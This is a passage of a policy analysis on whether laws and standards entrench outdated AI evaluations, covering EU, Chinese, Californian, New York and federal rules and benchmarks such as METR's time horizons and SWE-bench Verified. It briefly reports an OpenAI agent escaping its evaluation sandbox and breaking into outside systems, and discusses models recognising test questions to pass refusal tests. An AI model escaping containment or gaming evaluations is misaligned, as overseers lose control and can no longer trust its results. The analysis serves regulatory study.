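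Compliance is a bigger problem than the formula. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called it "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

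The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their AI use or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An inspector can buy a mattress and burn it to test it, but an applicant rejected by software may not know the software exists. Missing audits also leave the city with less evidence about whether the impact ratio identifies the most harmful tools.

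### China's question banks

China's figures are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it carries more weight in practice, because regulations from 2023 require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion, and providers use the standard to show that they have done the assessment properly.

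The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from content that the government considers politically dangerous to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In the main test, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two further banks contain at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first and no more than 5% of those in the second, which checks that it does not refuse everything.

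Providers also have to keep the questions up to date and are expected to update them at least once a month. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that none of the major regulatory frameworks defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. That is fair for the Chinese regulations it discusses, but the standard used to apply them sets pass marks. Their weakness is that the provider writes the questions, so a firm with mild questions will reach 90% more easily than a firm with hard ones, even if their models behave identically. In Virginia, an outside body ran the test and chose the photographs, so two algorithms with the same score had at least been tested on the same photographs.

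The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, less than two years after the technical document it builds on. A national committee on cybersecurity standards drafts such standards, and the state standards authorities issue them. China's standardisation law calls for a review at least every five years. These reviews cover the numerical requirements and the list of risks, since the providers are the ones who change the test questions.

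### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

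*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the Act gives little guidance beyond the phrase "state of the art" and leaves developers to work out what it means. The phrase resembles a dynamic reference to a standard that nobody publishes. A developer that relied on an outdated test could break the law even though nobody had amended the Act. A textile mill can look up the figure of 3.5 seconds, but a developer has to judge what the state of the art is and hope that the Commission agrees.

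The 10^25 figure is much more exact, but it determines which models need an evaluation, not whether they pass. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Independent experts drafted the Act's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they are complying with the Act until a European standard exists. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists the thirteen capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that developers should consider under the Code. The capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, helping with biological weapons and evading human oversight. The tendencies include hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and collusion with other AI systems.

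The Code specifies what to look for but not which questions, software or scoring to use. Signatories also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

American federal policy is even looser. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for developers to document their test sets, metrics and tools, but does not specify how much testing is enough. Under the FDA's guidance on AI in regulatory decisions, the evidence a firm needs depends on how it plans to use the model. El Filali and Bedar describe both as examples of the same restraint.

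### California's published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "defining and assessing thresholds" at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the evaluations. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days of making it.

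A firm can therefore replace an evaluation, whether poor or good, within weeks and without asking anyone. The main safeguard against losing a good one is that outsiders can read the explanation.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

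The argument is about policies in general, and a test is only one kind of policy. Leaving the test open also doesn't remove the danger of entrenchment. Singer and colleagues expect that California's first decisions about implementation, including which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape its practice for years. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, although neither worked there at the time. Both companies benefit from being able to choose their own evaluations.

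### Reasons for and against leaving the method open

The most common reason for not writing a specific test into law is that it would soon be out of date. El Filali and Bedar give the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. It was once a standard measure of models' knowledge, but leading models have now effectively solved it. A legislature would also have to specify much more than the questions, since small differences in how the software presents them can change the score. This is El Filali and Bedar's interpretation of why regulators hold back, and they do not cite regulators' own explanations.

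A second reason is that the best-known tests measured the wrong things. Prandi and colleagues checked an AI model's judgement against that of human experts, then used the model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the Code of Practice's categories. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. If the EU had written these benchmarks into the Act, developers would have worked on tests that provide almost no information about some of the risks that most worried the Act's drafters.

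The study does not rule out that better benchmarks existed. Four of its six benchmarks were general, and the other two tested for social bias and false information. The researchers left out coding tests, as well as the SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using. But the legislature would probably have chosen from the well-known general benchmarks, because most developers reported those.

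Levy and Perl object that regulators who leave everything open cannot tell whether anyone has complied. They propose that a public authority decide how often a system may fail and under what range of conditions, much as aviation rules allow a critical flight-control function to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers would then use statistical methods to estimate an upper limit on the true failure rate. The methods vary an input slightly many times, record the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and calculate how likely the system is to choose a wrong answer.

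This separates the pass mark from the procedure, which would make entrenchment less likely. The authority could keep its limit on failures while engineers replaced the method of measuring them, as long as the law did not name the method. The proposal suits an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl's own case study, better than a chatbot. Their method assumes that the confidence scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, which they acknowledge is not always true. It also excludes deliberate attacks, which matter a great deal for models that could help criminals.

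Rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling. A laboratory that ran 3,000 random trials without a failure could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about once in a thousand attempts. For a model with millions of users, that could still mean thousands of failures a day. A regulator could reasonably want a numerical limit on failures but find that no affordable evaluation can show whether a model meets it.

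### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

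The commitments announced so far concern how companies organise and check their safety work, and do not name any evaluations. That could change once auditors need something specific to check. If the minimum standards name particular evaluations, a later law might make those evaluations compulsory, as Congress did in 1953 with the textile trade's voluntary flammability test.

### What each instrument fixes

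| Instrument | What is fixed | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's police facial recognition act (expired 1 July 2026) | A NIST programme and a 98% pass mark | The legislature, by a new act; NIST could change the procedure at any time, and state officials could require more datasets |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The formula for the impact ratio, with no pass mark | The city's consumer and worker protection department, by proposal and comment; the City Council, by a new law |
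| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Minimum numbers of questions, pass marks and a list of risks | The state standards authorities, by a revised standard; providers update the questions |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | A duty to evaluate to the "state of the art" | The European Parliament and the Council, by new legislation; accepted practice can change without it |
| The EU Code of Practice | Risks to consider, but no particular test | The Commission's AI Office, by organising a revision with experts and developers |
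| California's SB 53 | A duty to publish thresholds and methods of assessment | The legislature, by a new act; each developer can change its own methods if it publishes them with reasons |
| The White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors and, from 2027, minimum internal controls | The White House and the companies, by agreement |

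## Whether law would freeze AI evaluations

None of these instruments cites a dated benchmark, so there is no frozen AI evaluation to study yet. If lawmakers did name one, slow rulemaking would probably keep it in force too long, because an AI evaluation can become obsolete before an agency finishes amending a rule. Incorporation by reference and legal protection for products that pass would have the same effect only if lawmakers drafted the law in certain ways, which most recent American bills avoid.

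### Citing a benchmark by date

Incorporation by reference freezes a test only if there is a dated edition to cite. One edition of a fabric test can stay useful for decades because the laboratory burns new cloth every time. An edition of a benchmark would normally contain the questions themselves, so every model would be tested on the same ones.

Developers could obtain any document that a US agency incorporated, so some test questions would end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately, and the scores would become unreliable.

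Keeping the questions secret would protect the test but prevent an agency from incorporating it by reference. The US government is already taking this approach with Executive Order 14409, which in June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that reaches the classified threshold, before selected partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

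No published edition binds the agency, so it can replace a worn-out question the same day. The Federation objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and wants federally funded research centres to check the standards. Secrecy also makes it harder for officials to learn about a better test, since researchers cannot easily improve on one they have never seen. A poor secret test could last for years without meeting the definition of entrenchment if officials never heard of a better one.

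A law could instead cite a document that explains how to write the questions, as China's standard does by setting minimum numbers of questions and listing the risks to cover. Laboratories would then write new questions for each round, much as they cut new strips of cloth for each fabric test. The document would still become outdated, but more slowly, because a list of risks stays current longer than a list of questions.

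A dated edition might also fix the test equipment and settings. Laboratories often test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from one during an evaluation that month and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. If a regulation had prescribed that sandbox and those settings, laboratories would have had to break the rule or repeat a procedure that had just gone badly wrong, unless the regulator promised not to enforce the rule.

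### Who decides what is state of the art

The EU's "state of the art" wording avoids naming an edition, but somebody still has to say which evaluations qualify. If the Commission's guidance recommended a particular benchmark, a cautious developer would run it, and probably keep running it until the guidance changed. Guidance is easier to change than a regulation, but officials still have to decide to change it, and the FTC took 42 years to do that with its cigarette guidance.

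Several American proposals give much of the choice of tests to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. The idea comes from the organisation Fathom. California adopted a version of it on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an organisation applying to be a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing verifiers by 2028, then review them regularly and revise them as technology changes.

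The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would go further and require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin proposed it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Applicants for a licence would have to explain how their benchmarks would keep pace with new models. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

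The bill could still tie a verifier to a dated document in one way, through the plan the verifier submits. The verifier can lose its licence for departing seriously from that plan, and the bill contains no procedure for amending it. If the plan named a benchmark without saying how to replace it, the verifier might have to keep using that benchmark until the department agreed to a change. The department could fix this in its regulations.

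Business groups have a different worry, that unofficial standards may bind companies in practice without the safeguards of ordinary rulemaking. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce raised this worry about an earlier version of the bill, under which a new commission would have written the standards. The Chamber asked whether the public would have a right to comment and whether companies could go to court. The final act dropped the commission and made the scheme voluntary, which answers much of the objection. The objection has more force where verification is compulsory, because verifiers can change their tests quickly partly by skipping those safeguards.

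### How long a failed test would stay in force

Suppose that a test is useful for L years after it becomes law, and that replacing it takes T years from the day it fails. Each test then spends L years working and T years not working, so the law names a failed test for this share of the time:

T / (L + T)

Five years is a reasonable starting point for T, the time it takes to replace a failed test in law, since a NHTSA rule of medium complexity takes about that long. If a test works for 30 years before it fails, the law specifies a failed test for 5 of every 35 years, or 14% of the time. If it works for only two years, as an AI benchmark might, the share is 5/7, or 71%.

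| Time to replace a failed test | Test useful for 30 years | Test useful for 10 years | Test useful for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 27% | 52% | 85% |
| 5 years | 14% | 33% | 71% |
| 1 year | 3% | 9% | 33% |
| 6 months | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 month | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

A procedure that works tolerably for fabric can therefore work very badly for AI, even if the agency is equally competent in both cases.

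The formula assumes that the test works when it becomes law, that it fails all at once, and that nobody starts on a replacement before then. An agency could do better by starting work on the next test as soon as the current one takes effect. With T = 5 and L = 2, the replacement would then arrive three years after the current test failed, so the law would specify a failed test for three years in every five, or 60% of the time. With L = 30, the replacement would be ready long before it was needed.

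A benchmark's useful life may start to run out before a rule takes effect, because agencies first publish a proposed rule and take comments. If the agency settles the text a year in advance, a benchmark that stays useful for two years works for only the first of its six years in force, and the share of that time in which it doesn't work rises to 83%. If the agency settles the text two years in advance, the benchmark never works while it is law.

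A failed test may remain in a regulation because there is no better one, not because it is entrenched. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to construct. If there is no better test, faster rulemaking would only let the agency withdraw the failed one sooner.

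The damage also depends on how the test fails. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon might become so easy that every new model reached the danger level. Developers would face needless restrictions, but few dangerous models would get through. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests could instead let unsafe models through. If models learned to recognise its questions, they would pass while still helping with the same requests when worded differently.

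### Faster ways to change a test

Guidance shortens T the most. If an agency could replace a benchmark as quickly as the FTC withdrew its cigarette guidance, a two-year benchmark would be out of date about 17% of the time. This figure assumes the agency acts at once, which the FTC did not do. Under the 180-day default for children's products, the benchmark would be out of date 20% of the time. That default takes effect without an agency vote, but only if a standards body has already written a replacement.

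The Commission can change the EU's computing threshold by delegated act, without a new law. If it could replace a benchmark that way in a year, the share would be 33%.

The FRONTIER Act relies on ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue the first rules and would have to review the rules on developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. Agencies often miss such deadlines, so the rules and reviews could be late. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments. If those requirements named a benchmark, changing it would be as hard as amending any other federal test.

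The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

Emergency powers shorten the harm from an outdated test but don't replace the test. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it had satisfied its verifier. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published. An outdated method could therefore delay the final order, although the Secretary could issue the provisional order without it. Emergency powers do nothing for a developer whose safe model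 fails a bad test, and they help the public only if someone notices the danger in time.

Another device is an expiry date. In an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, two of the main sections on frontier developers would have lapsed after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If such a law named a benchmark that stayed useful for two years, the benchmark would be out of date for at most a year before the law expired, though Congress could renew the law without updating the benchmark. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

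None of this is federal law yet. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What AI safe harbours protect

Legal protection would give AI developers a stake in keeping an old test only if they had to pass that test to be protected, and American lawmakers have mostly based protection on other conditions.

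The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework. One recognised framework is the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, which is a dynamic reference. Because a company can qualify for the defence by running a test that its own system fails, the law gives it little reason to prefer an easy test.

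Verification schemes first offered a more direct bargain. Under Fathom's model, as described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care in exchange for some protection from liability. California's SB 813 originally took this approach. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. That version stalled in 2025.

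The act that Newsom signed offers no such defence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the usual American rule for products that comply with safety standards. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an audit may provide evidence more about how a company works than about how its model scored.

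The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have courts presume that a developer or deployer was not liable if a licensed verifier had verified the system against the risk that caused the injury. The verification would have to be valid when the injury happened, whereas under the product laws in Texas, Michigan and Colorado, compliance depends on the rules in force when the maker built or sold the product. An AI developer would therefore have to keep meeting its verifier's current requirements to retain the presumption.

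To overcome the presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had caused the injury by misbehaving in one of several listed ways, such as misleading the verifier or hiding a newly discovered risk. Proof that the verifier's benchmark was useless would not be enough. In this respect, Ohio would protect AI developers more than Texas protects carmakers, since the Milburn family could try to show that the seat belt standard was inadequate.

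This protection comes with an unusually fast way to change the tests. A verifier could adopt a new benchmark as soon as it notified the attorney general in writing, who would then have six months to object. The attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, or if a system it had verified caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem.

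Lenient tests are probably a greater danger in Ohio than outdated ones. Developers could choose their verifier and would want one whose certificate was easy to get. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to be strict, but only after someone has been hurt. A verifier could also use the notice procedure to weaken a test as quickly as to improve it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

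The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. A court could not find wilful misconduct if the verifier had followed the department's rules. Developers would get no such immunity. The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties on developers for catastrophic risks, but it would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers.

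| Law or bill | Status | Who gets protection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI governance act | In force since January 2026 | Companies the attorney general sues | Finding the violation through testing or review |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Replaced | Certified developers | A certificate |
| California SB 813, as signed | In effect from January 2027 | Nobody, though an audit counts as evidence | An audit to an identified standard |
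| Ohio H.B. 628 | Sent to a committee in February 2026 | Verified developers and deployers | A certificate valid at the time of injury |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Licensed verifiers | A licence at the time of the assessment |

None of the five gives developers legal protection for a particular test result, but general product law might. If Congress required a named evaluation and courts treated AI models as products, developers that passed might gain the presumption that Texas already gives other manufacturers, without any new liability law.

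Other states are further behind. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that a law Virginia passed in April 2026 only orders a study of whether verification organisations are feasible.

### The case for writing tests into law early

Some people want legal tests even though they accept that the first ones would be poor. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both statements.

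*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from Fathom, argues that weak measurement is itself a reason to legislate. The public depends almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and the few independent laboratories fall far short of what serious oversight needs. A legal duty would bring evaluators money, staff and access to models, which they could use to build better tests. Fathom invented the scheme it recommends, so it has an interest in this argument. But its point about money seems right, because few developers will pay for an outside assessment that nobody requires.

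California's trade associations drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, so requiring audits was premature. The Chamber of Commerce pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. But if a committee takes four years to agree on a benchmark that stays useful for two, the first edition may be out of date when it appears.

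Whether an imperfect test is better than none depends partly on how much harm it does after it stops working, when people still trust its certificates. In an invented example that ignores the cost of testing, a working test prevents $10 million of harm a year. If it works for two years (L = 2) and then takes five years to replace (T = 5), it prevents $20 million of harm, so the law comes out ahead only if the false reassurance does less than $4 million of harm a year. If replacement took six months, the law would come out ahead as long as that harm stayed below $40 million a year.

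This calculation leaves out what regulators and evaluators learn along the way, which is the main benefit Anthropic had in mind. But that learning doesn't automatically improve the tests. NHTSA has gained engineers, laboratories and decades of crash data since 1967, and still has the same seat strength test. The CPSC's crib rules improved because the law made the next edition of the standard the default.

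Lawmakers can get much of the benefit by requiring evaluations and paying attention to the results, without naming a benchmark. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which could show which methods work. Ohio would require verifiers to report every year on whether existing evaluation resources were adequate. Outsiders would learn less, because the federal bill would exempt assessment reports from freedom of information requests and let developers publish them with trade secrets and cybersecurity details removed. The removed details might include what other evaluators need to build a better test.

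## Whether comparability and investment would freeze AI evaluations

The other two mechanisms depend less on how lawmakers word a rule. Regulators may keep an AI test so that new results can be compared with old ones, or because a new test would cost too much. Comparability is a stronger reason for safety thresholds, and cost for studies that need human participants. Elsewhere, both reasons seem weaker, because a laboratory can give an old model a new test and most AI tests are software.

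### Running old models on new tests

An old AI model is easier to keep than an old Pall Mall cigarette. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run a new test on the same model years later. A crosswalk between scores on two AI tests can therefore require little more than computing time.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published one in January 2026. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, repaired or removed faulty ones, and moved to different testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, including these:

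| Model | Time horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Time horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Both task sets put these six models in the same order. But the oldest models now look weaker and the recent ones stronger, so progress since 2023 looks faster, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error. METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both pieces of software and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the change.

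METR had old estimates for 33 models and reran fewer than half of them. Of the rest, some were too weak to affect the trend, some needed substantial changes to the tools they act through, and some were no longer publicly available.

Developers could solve the last problem, because they can withdraw a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still withdraws old models from public use, because the cost of offering them grows roughly in line with their number. A law that required an AI test could also require developers to restore access to a few withdrawn models whenever a regulator wanted to compare that test with a new one.

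The tools needed to run a test can become unavailable even if the model remains available. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for offensive text, relies on an online service called the Perspective API to score each answer. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that the service will soon shut down. A regulation that named this benchmark would have the same problem the mattress rule had with Pall Malls.

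### Moving a safety threshold

A test is harder to change if a legal duty depends on a particular score, because a new test would need a new threshold. The US government's classified cyber benchmark works this way, since the government asks developers for early access only to models that reach its threshold.

If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt based on METR's old tasks, which put its horizon at 138 minutes. It would have been covered based on the new tasks, which put it at 214 minutes, even though neither the model nor the law had changed. The margins of error on both estimates include three hours, so METR could not have been sure either time whether GPT-5 met the threshold.

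The Department of Energy's method for refrigerators would help here. Suppose the threshold had been 90 minutes on the old tasks. Claude Opus 4 and o3 scored close to that, at 86 and 94 minutes, and averaged 111 minutes on the new tasks, so 111 minutes would become the new threshold. Two models are very few to base a law on, and the conversion works only near that score, because the GPT-4 models' scores moved in the opposite direction. Still, a regulator could do this in an afternoon with published figures.

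The conversion keeps the threshold about as strict as before, which is useful only if the old threshold was set at the right level. According to METR (2026), companies could until recently help rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Then o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. But when 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory work, those with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the three core tasks than those with only the internet. Beating experts on the benchmark was a poor sign of how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and a careful conversion to another written benchmark would have preserved the error.

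Models can also improve beyond the range a test can measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours and required those tasks as the test, nobody could say with confidence which models had reached it.

### Scores that depend on the set-up

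Developers have often changed how they run a benchmark while keeping its name. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's 2026 post about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compares how companies ran the benchmark's 500 tasks. Anthropic tested one model on 489 of them and later models on all 500. It also changed the tools it gave the models, and averaged its results over 5 attempts, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used 477 tasks. Readers compared the scores as if they came from the same test.

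Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that the scaffold, the software that operates an agent, has an outsized effect on results. On a simple science benchmark, one model scored between 74% and 80% when only the prompt and a randomness setting changed, though this variation could have been chance because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

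A regulator would want everyone to use the same set-up, and the obvious way to ensure that is to prescribe one. This is probably the most likely way for comparability to freeze an AI evaluation. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trying the model on practice tasks. If a regulation required a scaffold chosen in 2026, a model from 2029 might work badly with it and look less capable than it is. A dangerous model could then stay below a legal threshold.

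The essay suggests running the standard set-up alongside the company's own and publishing both scores. It argues that "standardized methodology does not mean frozen methodology". Its example is Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which has changed its tests repeatedly since 1997 and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. However, Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, so it can change a test without changing anyone's legal duties.

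### How a benchmark persists without a law

No one is required to use a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, but popular benchmarks can still outlast their usefulness. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) gives several reasons. A benchmark becomes a standard because a famous model did well on it. Companies like tests that show their models winning, and a change would break the continuity of published rankings and cast doubt on earlier claims. The benchmark's creators have reputations and software to protect. And since no regulation requires anyone to check whether a benchmark still works, people keep using it.

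Much the same interests keep product tests in place, though AI benchmarks lack the legal rules that also protect those tests. The argument is based on other studies and does not include a measure of how long bad benchmarks last. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports part of it.

OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024. Each task describes a fault in a real open-source program, and the model has to fix the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. Many tasks in the original collection were flawed, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

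On 23 February 2026, OpenAI told developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as the name of a new function. A model that solved none of the faulty tasks would score at most 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training.

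Not everyone has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. According to the essay on evaluations, Anthropic reported scores on it for its Mythos and Opus 4.7 models. Epoch AI, a research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still lists it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement. The next day an independent programmer posted *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an audit that found 15–24% of its cases were unsolvable. In July, about five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the faulty tests were too strict and others too lenient. By July the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

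If a law had required developers to report SWE-bench Verified scores, OpenAI could not have dropped the benchmark with a blog post. If an agency had begun an ordinary amendment that February and taken five years, it would finish in 2031. It would probably have proposed SWE-bench Pro, and in July would have had to either start again or adopt a test that its sponsor had disowned. After July, though, the old benchmark would not have been entrenched in the strict sense, because OpenAI named no better one. The sensible course would have been to withdraw the requirement, as the FTC did with its tar figures.

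A mandate might also have helped by making every company use the same tasks and the same number of attempts. OpenAI audited the benchmark voluntarily, eighteen months after publishing it, and a mandate might have paid for an audit sooner.

San Joaquin and colleagues want the law to require that kind of checking. They propose that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of benchmarks that developers should no longer use for safety-critical capabilities, with reasons, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to read old scores. Developers could appeal, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation. The office could retire a test without first finding a better one, which is often the slowest part of changing a rule. Some benchmarks need this attention. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined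 in MMLU.

### What it costs to change an AI test

One run of an AI test can cost less than a dollar or thousands of dollars. A table in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of testing one system once. A set of airline customer-service tasks costs between $0.31 and $180, depending mainly on the model and its scaffold. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Reliable results need repeated runs, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000.

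These are not switching costs, because a laboratory pays them whichever test the law requires, and the same computers can run a different benchmark. Secure facilities are similar. A laboratory may need a guarded network and cleared staff to handle classified questions, which makes entering the business expensive, but it can put new questions on the same network.

Most of the cost of switching to a new AI test is the cost of creating it. METR reports that two leading biology benchmarks, VCT and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Comparing a model with people adds to the cost. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do its tasks, but it has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. If a regulator wanted 30 new tasks of 16 hours each, paying three experts $150 an hour to attempt each one would cost $216,000,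 not including the cost of writing the tasks.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this cost rises as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that the best models fail. They also argue that private producers will spend too little on good tests, since most of the benefit goes to others. Both points are plausible. However, the accelerating rise in cost is an assumption of their model, and their evidence for it is the high pay of expert evaluators on one labour platform.

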